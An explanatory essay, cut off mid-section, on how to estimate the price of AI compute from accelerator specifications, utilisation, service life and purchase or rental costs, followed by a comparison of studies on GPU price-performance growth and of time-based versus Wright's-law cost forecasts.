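# Forecasting the price of compute from AI chips and the investment in them

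## What is the price of compute, and how is it worked out from a chip?

The price of compute is what a given amount of calculation costs. In artificial intelligence (AI), that calculation mostly consists of training neural networks and running the trained ones, and almost all of it takes place on specialised chips in data centres. Chip makers sell machines with a certain speed, and cloud companies rent them out by the hour, but neither quotes a price per calculation. Working out that price requires estimating how fast the machine really works, how long it will stay in use and what else its owner has to pay for.

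Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on how to forecast computing power, estimates that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both, so readers often have to work out from the context which one they mean.

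Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of purchase price (FLOP/s per dollar). The price of compute is dollars per FLOP carried out, including the chip and everything else the user pays for. One operation costs roughly a billionth of a billionth of a dollar, so it is easier to use the inverse, FLOP per dollar.

The chips used for AI are called AI accelerators. Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units) because they were originally designed to draw images. Drawing an image consists largely of matrix multiplications whose parts don't depend on one another, so a chip can work on thousands of them at once, and neural networks use the same arithmetic. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs (tensor processing units), and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in late 2022, is a convenient example because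 the public evidence on prices is probably best for it and its close relatives, although faster generations have followed.

### Why AI forecasts need the price

Many forecasts of AI progress turn on a question about budgets: in which year could a developer afford a training run of a given size? Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines, which *Transformative AI and Compute* describes component by component, answers it with a product of three terms:

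effective compute in a given year = spending in dollars × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress

The first two terms give the number of operations a developer can buy. The third corrects for better algorithms, which let a later developer reach the same result with fewer operations. For example, if a developer spends $100 million when a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, the budget covers 10²⁶ FLOP. If better algorithms have halved the operations a task needs since the base year, the run is equivalent to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of base-year compute.

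Because the terms multiply, a forecast of FLOP per dollar that is off by a factor of three makes the estimate of affordable compute off by a factor of three, even if the other terms are right. Cotra thought the hardware forecast was probably the least informed part of the model. The terms also may not be independent, because heavy spending on chips can change their price. A forecaster who projects spending and price separately will miss this effect.

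### How fast a chip really runs

A number format specifies how many bits a computer uses to store each number. A 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits, while a 16-bit format keeps only two or three. Neural networks work well with low-precision numbers. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less time to move, so the same area of chip can process more of them per second.

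For the H100, Nvidia lists 67 trillion FLOP/s in the ordinary 32-bit format, 1,979 trillion in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, and 3,958 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. The last two figures assume sparsity, a mode in which half the entries of a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern and the chip skips them. Training runs rarely use it, and according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* documentation, the speeds without it are half as high. That leaves about 990 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, or roughly 10¹⁵. Using the listed BF16 figure instead would make compute appear to cost half its actual price.

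Even the lower figure is a peak, which a chip reaches only when all its arithmetic units are constantly in use. The share of the peak that a real workload achieves is its utilisation. (Technical papers use the term "model FLOPs utilization", or MFU, and count only the operations the model requires, not any that the software repeats to save memory.) *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) attributes the shortfall to memory bandwidth, network latency and software overhead. The first two mean that data often arrives too slowly to keep the chip busy.

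Cotra assumed a utilisation of about one third. Meta did somewhat better with its Llama 3 models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38 to 43 per cent on clusters of up to 16,000 H100s. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a much smaller project on filtering training data, measured 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100. The paper gives this as 56 per cent of the chip's peak, and as 70 per cent of an estimate of the fastest matrix multiplication an H100 can manage in practice.

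Utilisation can also fall far below 40 per cent. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, trained its Beam model on 6,144 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives utilisation of 21 per cent in steady operation, 18 per cent including the slow minutes after each restart, and 8 to 14 per cent in a later stage of training on longer texts. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks. This design needs fewer operations but makes the chips exchange more data per operation, which may explain part of the shortfall from 40 per cent.

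Time lost during training reduces a cluster's output further. Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions in 54 days but kept productive time above 90 per cent. Reflection managed 77 per cent in the main phase of training. The combined effect can be calculated from the totals for Beam, which uses 23.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) for each token, or piece of text, and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter and token, that makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At peak speed for the full 21.9 days, the cluster could have carried out 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so about 13 per cent of its rated capacity went into training the model.

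A utilisation figure means little unless the reader knows which number format's peak it is measured against. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures training in a 4-bit format against the chip's 16-bit peak, so utilisation can exceed 100 per cent. The measure is sound, but multiplying it by the much higher 4-bit peak would overstate the chip's output several times over.

### From a chip to FLOP per dollar

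With these quantities the calculation is short:

FLOP per dollar = peak speed × utilisation × service life ÷ cost

Service life is the time, in seconds, that the chip spends in use. Take an H100 at $26,000, the price for 2025 in the data of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Give it a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 40 per cent utilisation and four years of continuous use, which is 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds. Then:

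10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 1.26 × 10⁸ ≈ 5.0 × 10²² FLOP over the chip's life

5.0 × 10²² ÷ 26,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar

On these numbers about seven H100s, working for all four years, could repeat the training of GPT-3.

This counts only the chip. An accelerator works inside a server, with ordinary processors, memory and power supplies around it, and a large training run links many servers by a fast network. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the hardware and energy cost of the final training run for 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. On average, the accelerator chips made up 44 per cent of this cost, the rest of the server 29 per cent, the network between servers 17 per cent and energy 9 per cent.

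If $26,000 is 44 per cent of the total, the total is about $59,000 per chip, and the result falls from 1.9 × 10¹⁸ to about 8.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

Those shares describe past training runs, mostly on chips older than the H100, and are based on little evidence. For the server's share, Cottier and colleagues had three comparisons of the price of a complete eight-chip Nvidia server with that of eight loose chips, which gave ratios of 1.54, 1.69 and 1.66. For the network, they used an estimate from one of Nvidia's reference designs of 19 per cent of the whole cluster's price, equivalent to multiplying the server cost by 1.23. They also mention a cost breakdown of an H100 server that implies a ratio of only about 1.4. With that ratio, the hardware comes to $45,000 per chip, and a dollar buys about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP before energy costs.

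Energy probably makes up a smaller share of the cost for an H100 as well. The chip draws up to 700 watts. Cottier and colleagues assume that a GPU system averages 75 per cent of its rated power, and that cooling and power distribution add another 10 to 25 per cent. Four years of use would then take 20,000 to 23,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost less than $2,000 at 8 cents each. The other parts of the server also need power, but the $5,300 implied by the 9 per cent share still looks high.

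However, Cottier and colleagues left out the building, the data centre's staff, maintenance and the interest on any loan for the hardware. So $59,000 may be too high for the items it includes, but it omits others that an owner has to pay for. They also break down the cost of developing four well-known models, which is broader than the cost of compute because it includes the pay of researchers and engineers. Hardware makes up 47 to 64 per cent of that cost, pay 29 to 49 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent.

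### Renting instead of owning

The rental price of a chip has to cover the cloud company's spending on the chip, server, electricity, building and staff, plus a profit, so *Transformative AI and Compute* suggests rent as a proxy for the full price. At roughly $2 per chip per hour and 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 carries out 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, or about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that rate, GPT-3's training run would cost around $500,000.

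The costs of owning and renting an H100 are surprisingly close here. Over the 35,000 hours in four years, $59,000 is $1.69 an hour, which leaves only 31 cents of the $2 rent to cover the building, staff, financing, hours without a customer and profit. This suggests that the older cost shares do overstate what an H100 needs around it, or that $2 is a low rent.

Cottier and colleagues found a wider gap. Training costs estimated from rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those estimated from purchase prices and energy. They expected rental prices to overstate what the largest developers pay, since most of these own their hardware or have private agreements. When they asked cloud providers for quotes, some were substantially below the public price, so they used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment as their default.

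The few training runs with known costs do not show which method is better. Meta's OPT-175B model cost about $1.98 million to train, based on the hourly rate in its training log. The rental method gave an estimate of $1.5 million, and the ownership method gave $700,000. But the ownership method was more accurate for BLOOM, a model of almost the same size.

Researchers also disagree about what "cost" should mean. *Report on Frontier Model Training* counts the purchase of all the hardware needed for a run, plus running expenses during the model's development, and objects to rental prices that depend on commitments lasting for years after the model is finished. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the hardware value used up by the training run, plus energy, came to $40 million. A company has to raise the larger sum before it can start,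 but a forecast of FLOP per dollar needs the smaller one, because the chips go on to do other work.

### Four prices for the same chip

Even the plainest entry in the formula, the cost of the chip, has several possible meanings.

The list price is the price the seller publishes. Sellers now rarely publish one for the most important accelerators. Epoch AI suggests that the last flagship Nvidia product with a list price may have been an eight-chip A100 server, listed at $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per chip including its share of the server.

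The transaction price is what buyers pay, and outsiders have to estimate it. For the H100, CNBC reported analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 in March 2024, without separating chips from servers, and the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a range of $20,000 to $23,000 that September. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided perhaps the best evidence in late 2025, when he said the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion. That is $25,000 per chip, although both figures look rounded. Epoch AI uses $30,000 for 2023, $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025.

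A company that designs custom chips, meaning chips mainly for its own data centres, pays a procurement cost instead. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which does the physical design and oversees production. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make and that Google pays about $4,100 for it, since Broadcom earns a gross margin of around 60 per cent. Amazon's Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000 and has roughly two thirds of an H100's rated speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* dataset lists Nvidia's chips at transaction prices and Google's at procurement cost, because each is what the final customer pays. This is reasonable for measuring what the owners of the chips spend, but for custom chips it understates what they cost to rent, since Google and Amazon add their own margin.

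The rental price, in dollars per chip per hour, depends on the length of the commitment and how scarce chips are at the time, so it can change for the same chip.

The production cost, before the seller's margin, is lower than all four. Cottier and colleagues put it at about $5,300 for an H100 chip. At that figure, the formula gives 9.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, nearly five times as much as at $26,000. No customer can buy at production cost, but the gap between the two figures indicates how far the price could fall without any better chip.

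### How far the answer moves

The table starts from the H100 example, for the chip alone, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| Starting point: $26,000, 16-bit format, 40% utilisation, four years | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Price of $20,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Price of $40,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Utilisation of 56% | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Utilisation of 18% | 0.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Service life of six years | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ |
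| Service life of three years | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 8-bit format | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 32-bit format | 0.13 × 10¹⁸ |

The number format makes the largest difference. Developers of large models have little reason to train in the standard 32-bit format today, but long-run charts still often use it, presumably because it allows comparison with older chips. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) plots 32-bit speed against purchase price alone. On that basis, an H100 delivers about a fifteenth as much computation per dollar as it does in BF16. The 8-bit row is probably too favourable, because a chip that calculates twice as fast also needs its data twice as fast, so utilisation may drop.

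Epoch AI avoids choosing a number format by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, which gives an H100 the same score at 16 bits as at 8. This makes it easier to compare chips across formats, but it leaves out the saving when developers find that a model trains just as well on shorter numbers.

A chip's service life is partly a matter of judgement. Epoch AI thinks three to six years is typical. Cottier and colleagues treated breakdowns as a minor cost, because Nvidia's warranty covers them, and based depreciation on obsolescence rather than a fixed life. They assumed that a chip loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, so that after one year it is worth about 72 per cent of its purchase price. Today's price of compute therefore depends a little on how fast people expect it to fall, because faster progress makes existing chips lose value sooner and each hour of use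 more expensive. When Cottier and colleagues more than doubled the depreciation rate, their cost estimates rose by 30 per cent on average.

The estimate changes more when several assumptions are wrong in the same direction. A price of $40,000, utilisation of 18 per cent and a life of three years give 4.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. A price of $20,000, utilisation of 56 per cent and a life of six years give 5.3 × 10¹⁸, twelve times as much, for the same chip in the same format. Neither combination is likely, but the spread is similar to the 90 per cent range that Cottier and colleagues give for the cost of an individual run on GPUs, which is 0.3 to 4 times the estimate.

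Forecasters who mainly want the rate of change have an easier task, because a constant proportional error cancels when they divide one year's figure by another's. Cottier and colleagues found that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year by the ownership method and 2.5-fold by the rental method, even though the two methods' cost estimates differed by a factor of two. If the error changes over time, however, it distorts the growth rate. For example, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit speeds partway through a series looks like progress in price-performance, and a series of peak speeds won't show a decline in utilisation as chips get faster.

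### Yearly growth and doubling time

Some sources state the pace of improvement as growth per year and others as a doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double at a constant rate. For a yearly growth rate g and a doubling time T in years:

T = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)  and  g = 2^(1/T) − 1

Epoch AI's figure for the chips sold from 2023 to 2025 is 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ ln 1.49 = 0.693 ÷ 0.399, or 1.7 years. Because growth compounds, a doubling time of two years corresponds to 41 per cent a year, not 50. Cottier and colleagues use a depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. This is a yearly factor of 10^0.14 = 1.38, or 38 per cent growth, and a doubling time of about 2.2 years.

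The price of compute falls by a smaller percentage than FLOP per dollar grows. If a dollar buys 49 per cent more operations, each one costs 1 ÷ 1.49 = 67 per cent of what it did, a fall of 33 per cent. The growth rate also depends on whether a source adjusts for inflation. Epoch AI's 49 per cent is in constant 2025 dollars, and without the adjustment it is 45 per cent.

An error in today's price leads to an error in forecast dates, which can be calculated with the same logarithms. Suppose spending and algorithms stay fixed, FLOP per dollar grows by 49 per cent a year, and a forecaster starts with a figure for FLOP per dollar that is three times too high. Every milestone in the forecast will then be about 2.8 years too early (ln 3 ÷ ln 1.49). At 38 per cent growth, the error is 3.4 years.

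## How fast has price-performance improved so far?

Most published estimates of price-performance growth since 2006 are between 20 and 50 per cent a year, or a doubling every 1.7 to 3.7 years. Nearly all use the same statistical method, so they differ mainly because the researchers chose different chips, number formats, prices and years.

### Fitting a line to the logarithm

The method starts from a list of chips with a speed, a price and a release date for each. Researchers divide speed by price, take the logarithm and plot it against the date. On a logarithmic scale every doubling adds the same height, so growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line. They then fit the line that lies closest to the points:

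ln(FLOP/s per dollar) = a + b × year

The slope b gives the yearly growth rate, e^b − 1, and the doubling time, ln 2 ÷ b. In studies that use base-10 logarithms, the doubling time is 0.301 divided by the slope.

Most estimates come with an interval that indicates how precisely the data determine the slope. The usual calculation assumes that the trend is a single straight line and that the data points are independent. It doesn't allow for a rate that changed during the period or will change later.

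### The long record and the slowdown

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, reconstructed the cost of computation from 1850 to 2006, starting with clerks who added columns of figures by hand. He measured speed by performance on standard tasks, which changed from simple addition to benchmark programs as machines improved. He measured cost by combining the yearly expense of owning a machine with estimates of its operating costs, adjusted for inflation. On this basis, computation became about seven trillion times cheaper.

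Nearly all of that improvement came after the trend broke around 1944. Nordhaus fitted a line whose slope could change every ten years, and found that the cost of computing hardly fell before 1945. After that, computing power per dollar doubled every 1.5 to 1.9 years until 1975, every 3.2 years from 1975 to 1985, every 0.9 years from 1985 to 1995, and every 1.1 years from 1995 to 2006.

*Trends in the cost of computing*, from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, took from an earlier version of these data the rule of thumb that computing became ten times cheaper every four years in the 1980s and 1990s. AI Impacts (2017) then found that graphics chips had not kept up that pace. Using launch prices and peak 32-bit speeds from Wikipedia, it found that the lowest price of computing fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Archived price lists from Passmark, a benchmarking site, showed price-performance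 doubling every 3.7 years, or rising tenfold in 12 years. That is growth of about 21 per cent a year, compared with 78 per cent under the old rule.

Grace (2017), who announced the result, acknowledged its weaknesses. Large errors in single points hardly matter to a century-long trend that covers many orders of magnitude, but an error of a factor of three can hide all the progress made over a few years. The new prices also didn't line up with the old trend, and often looked far cheaper than it would have predicted. Grace still thought the slowdown was probably real. Neither dataset showed a slowdown within the years it covered, so if there was one, it came earlier.

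In 2022, Epoch AI combined two older datasets to study 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance in the 32-bit format doubled every 2.46 years (95 per cent interval 2.24 to 2.72). The doubling time was 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13) for the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, and 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52) for the 57 GPUs that had the best price-performance in their month of release.

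The machine-learning figure is the most relevant to AI, but it may partly reflect laboratories moving to better cards over time. Its interval is also wide enough to include the other two estimates. Epoch AI therefore preferred a doubling time of about 2.5 years, and considered anything below two years or above three implausible. It also found 16-bit speeds for 91 of the GPUs, which gave a doubling time of 2.3 years with an interval of 1.7 to 3.6. That interval is too wide to show any difference between the formats.

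Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, fitted a trend to the same 470 GPUs, with prices in constant 2021 dollars, but let the growth rate change in 2015. They found that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years before 2015 and every 3.7 years afterwards. Their table gives the two rates as 14.2 and 8.1 "% per year", but these are in base-10 logarithms and are equivalent to ordinary growth of 39 and 21 per cent a year. For CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, progress had fallen to about 3 per cent a year.

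This is fairly good evidence that one constant rate doesn't describe the period, but the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The interval for the later doubling time runs from 2.7 to 6 years. Coyle and Hampton picked 2015 to space their breakpoints evenly, and the date doesn't fit well with AI Impacts' data, which show slow progress from 2011 onwards. The 32-bit speeds also leave out tensor cores, the circuits for multiplying small matrices that Nvidia added to its data-centre chips in 2017. So the data show slower progress in the same years that manufacturers turned to improvements that 32-bit speeds don't capture.

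Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) focused on the accelerators used for well-known AI models. For the 33 with usable prices, 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.1 years (90 per cent interval 1.6 to 2.9). Most prices were launch prices adjusted for inflation. For chips that customers could only rent, such as TPUs, Epoch AI used Google's cloud prices less an assumed 40 per cent profit margin. An AMD gaming card scored best, though few developers would choose it for a large training run. Epoch AI warned that 32-bit comparisons are biased against specialised chips. On the same chip, tensor cores working in 16 bits were on average eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

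### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

A more recent study, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), excludes gaming cards. It covers 102 models released from 2007 to 2025, with launch prices for 68 of them. Performance per dollar grew by 41 per cent a year in 16-bit arithmetic, doubling every 2.0 years, and by 31 per cent a year in 32-bit arithmetic, doubling every 2.5 years. Counting the speeds with sparsity would add about eight or nine percentage points to each growth rate. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose by 62 per cent a year, but performance per dollar grew more slowly because launch prices rose by 15 per cent a year.

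These prices are in launch-year dollars. Adjusted for inflation of around 2.5 per cent a year, the 16-bit figure would be about 44 per cent.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their results with Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 30 per cent a year in both formats. They say the 16-bit results differ because Epoch AI included many rarely used devices from different makers and kept tensor cores separate from ordinary arithmetic units, while their own study counts whichever is faster on each chip. Their approach is closer to what a developer gets for the money. However, chips before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the series starts with 32-bit speeds, switches to 16-bit speeds in 2016 and to tensor cores in 2017. The fitted yearly rate spreads both jumps evenly over 18 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trend will continue at this pace.

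### What the average dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

All these studies since 2017 fit lines to models of chip, or to the cheapest ones on a list. A card that hardly anyone bought counts as much as the H100. In August 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that starts from sales instead. For each quarter from the beginning of 2023 to the end of 2025, it adds up the computing performance of all the chips sold and divides by what buyers spent on them:

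performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

This gives an average that weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it that quarter. The data cover 24 accelerators, with peak speeds taken from their specification sheets. Each chip has one representative price, except the H100 and H200, whose prices fall from year to year. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars and cover only the chips, not the servers.

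Epoch AI's fitted line for price-performance rises by 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still gives 49 per cent as the current rate. But price-performance grew by about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. The quarterly averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's published figures for each chip, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

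| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023 Q2 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 2024 Q1 | 0.94 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024 Q3 | 1.03 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

A spending-weighted average of price-performance can change even when no new chip is released. It rises if an old chip gets cheaper, as the H100 did, or if buyers shift towards better-value chips. In early 2023, almost a third of spending went to a mixed group that included Google's TPUs, whose measured price-performance is high partly because Epoch AI uses Google's procurement cost as their price. As H100 sales took off, that group's share shrank and the average fell, although no chip had become worse. A new generation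 has little effect on the average until it sells in volume, so the series lags behind release dates.

This measure is better for many forecasts because it reflects what buyers got for their money. It's less suitable for tracking technical progress, since it combines improvements in chips with changes in what people buy.

The twelve quarterly data points are also far from independent, because consecutive quarters consist largely of the same chips at the same prices. The series contains one change of chip generation, and the fitted rate depends heavily on where that change falls in the window. Fitting the same line gives growth of about 19 per cent a year for 2023 and 2024 alone, and about 83 per cent for 2024 and 2025 alone. Both rates are well outside the published interval, which Epoch AI calculated by refitting the line to random resamples of the data.

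In Epoch AI's figures for early 2023, an H100 offered only about 27 per cent more performance per dollar than an A100, Nvidia's flagship from 2020. By contrast, the first Blackwell chip, the GB200, offered more than twice as much performance per dollar in late 2024 as the H100 had in early 2023. A series that included the move from the A100 to the H100 would probably show a lower rate of improvement.

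Some evidence from a longer period points the other way. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, a later Blackwell chip, is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 from 2016. Over nine years, that is also 49 per cent a year. But this compares only two chips, and the P100 came out a year before tensor cores.

A further problem with the GB300 figure is that Epoch AI's method of multiplying speed by the number of bits cancels out a switch to shorter numbers only if halving the bits doubles the speed. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's B300, which belongs to the same Blackwell Ultra generation as the GB300, performs 4,500 trillion operations per second in 8 bits and 14,000 trillion in 4 bits, about three times as many. Multiplied by the number of bits, the B300's 8-bit speed is about 120 times the P100's and its 4-bit speed about 180 times. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly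 200 times the P100, so it appears to have used the 4-bit speed.

For a developer who trains in 8 or 16 bits, the GB300 would then score around 1.5 in late 2025, not 2.33. Using that value in the quarterly series lowers the growth rate from 49 to about 40 per cent a year. This is close to the rate for Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007, although the match may be partly coincidental.

### Is the trend faster than exponential?

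Some forecasters think all these rates are too low because they come from short periods. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, extends a well-known chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that begins in 1900. The points curve upwards on the chart's logarithmic scale, which means the doubling time is getting shorter. The post put the doubling time at 0.93 years in 2023 and projected that compute would become roughly 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about 10 times on an ordinary exponential trend.

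The argument is that each computing technology, from mechanical calculators to GPUs, improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. A trend line fitted only to the GPU years covers just one of these curves. It leaves out any gains from the next technology, and so far a new technology has always followed the last.

There is strong statistical evidence that growth has not followed a single exponential. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six long series, including calculations per second and their cost, using only record-setting machines. They rejected a constant rate in all six, even after allowing for errors that persist from one observation to the next. However, they could not tell whether growth had accelerated smoothly or followed two ordinary exponentials with a break between them, because both fitted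 about equally well. The two curves lie close together over the historical data but diverge enormously afterwards, so a good fit to the past is little help in choosing between the forecasts.

The evidence from within the electronic era favours a break over smooth acceleration. If growth had accelerated smoothly, Nordhaus's doubling times after 1945 should have shortened each decade. Instead, they lengthened until 1985, shortened sharply and then lengthened slightly. The doubling time of 0.93 years that the post gives for 2023 is also what Nordhaus measured for 1985 to 1995, and no later study of price-performance has found progress nearly that fast. A former chip designer made a similar point in a comment on the post, counting 6 years for a hundredfold improvement from 1997, 9 years for the next and 11 for the one after that.

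The recent points on the chart are also doubtful. A table in the post compares the ordinary arithmetic speed of gaming cards, wrongly labelled as 8-bit, to the H100's 8-bit tensor speed with sparsity. Part of the apparent improvement therefore comes from switching to a different measure of speed.

Performance per dollar has since grown much more slowly than predicted. At a constant doubling time of 0.93 years, it would have grown nearly eightfold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, but in Epoch AI's series it grew 2.5-fold. That series is an average, whereas the chart tracks the best value available, but the best value has also grown more slowly than predicted. The post's newest point was a $270 gaming card, which provides about 2.5 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. The best chip in Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, provides 3.6 × 10¹², and only at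 Google's procurement cost. A new technology could still speed up growth, but the historical curve is not a good reason to expect one by a particular date.

### How far the estimates diverge

The table extends each estimate for ten years at a constant rate.

| Estimate | Chips and period | Format and price basis | Doubling time (years) | Improvement in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, Passmark data | Cheapest GPUs, 2011–2017 | Benchmark score, prices at the time | 3.7 | 6.5 times |
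| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs of all kinds, 2015–2022 | 32-bit, constant dollars | 3.7 | 6.5 times |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Top GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit, purchase price | 2.95 | 10 times |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | All 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit, purchase price | 2.46 | 17 times |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | AI accelerators, 2010–2023 | 32-bit, constant dollars | 2.1 | 27 times |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit, launch-year dollars | 2.5 | 15 times |
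| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit, launch-year dollars | 2.0 | 31 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Speed × bits, constant dollars | 1.7 | 54 times |

The highest result is about eight times the lowest. If a dollar buys 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP today, as in the H100 example for the chip alone, it would buy between 1.2 × 10¹⁹ and 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP ten years later. The statistical uncertainty within a single study can be about as large. The ends of Epoch AI's latest interval correspond to ten-year improvements of 22-fold and 159-fold.

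Some of the differences in the table are probably noise. The interval for Epoch AI's 26 machine-learning GPUs, 1.54 to 3.13 years, includes every estimate except the two slowest. Other differences are real, because the studies measure different things. Gaming cards and data-centre chips serve different markets, and the best-value chip on sale in a given month may not improve at the same rate as the average purchase. The number format also matters, most clearly in the work of Del Sozzo and colleagues, where the same 68 chips improve 15-fold in ten years for 32-bit arithmetic and 31-fold for 16-bit.

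Estimates based on data-centre chips and 16-bit speeds are the most relevant to the cost of training large models, and they suggest an improvement of about 40 per cent a year. That rate includes gains from the move to shorter numbers and the introduction of tensor cores, so a forecaster who expects no further jumps of that kind has reason to use a rate closer to the 32-bit estimates of 20 to 30 per cent. Over ten years, price-performance would improve 29-fold at 40 per cent a year and a little over ninefold at 25 per cent.

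## Does the price fall with time or with investment?

The trend lines so far depend only on the date. Extended to 2035, such a line gives the same price of compute whether companies buy a million AI accelerators a year until then or a hundred million. But manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. If this also holds for accelerators, the surge in AI investment since 2023 should bring prices down faster than the older trends suggest, and a slump in investment should slow the fall.

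### The time rule and Wright's law

The time rule is a generalised version of Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general version, the cost of one unit of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year:

cost in year t = starting cost × e^(−μt)

The rate μ differs between technologies, and the yearly fall is 1 − e^(−μ).

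Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aircraft production by Theodore Wright. It replaces the calendar with cumulative output, meaning all the units ever made:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative output ÷ starting cumulative output)^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative output lowers the cost by the fraction 1 − 2^(−w), often called the learning rate. The usual explanation is learning by doing. Engineers and workers find improvements as they work, and cumulative output is a rough measure of their practice.

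If cumulative output grows at a steady rate r, it is proportional to e^(rt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives:

cost in year t = starting cost × e^(−wrt)

This is the time rule with μ = wr. While r stays constant, the two rules predict the same costs, so we can't tell from cost data which one is right. Their predictions differ when r changes.

If the learning rate is 20 per cent (w = 0.32), cost falls each year by a fraction 1 − 0.8^(1/T), where T is the number of years cumulative output takes to double.

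| Cumulative output doubles every | Fall in cost per year | Fall over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 11% | 43% |
| Nine months | 26% | 77% |

A forecaster who fitted the time rule while output was doubling every two years would expect costs to keep falling by 11 per cent a year. If Wright's law is right and output starts doubling every nine months, their forecast of costs in five years will be about 2.5 times too high.

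The fall in costs would speed up gradually, because cumulative output includes everything made during the years of slower growth. If annual output switched from doubling every two years to doubling every nine months, costs would fall by about 14 per cent in the first year, 19 per cent in the second and 22 per cent in the third, with the annual decline approaching 26 per cent only later.

### Counting chips or counting compute

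New AI computing capacity also takes nine months to double, according to Epoch AI, but putting that figure straight into Wright's law would be a mistake. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. A chip that is twice as fast therefore counts as twice as much output, even if the factory made no more chips.

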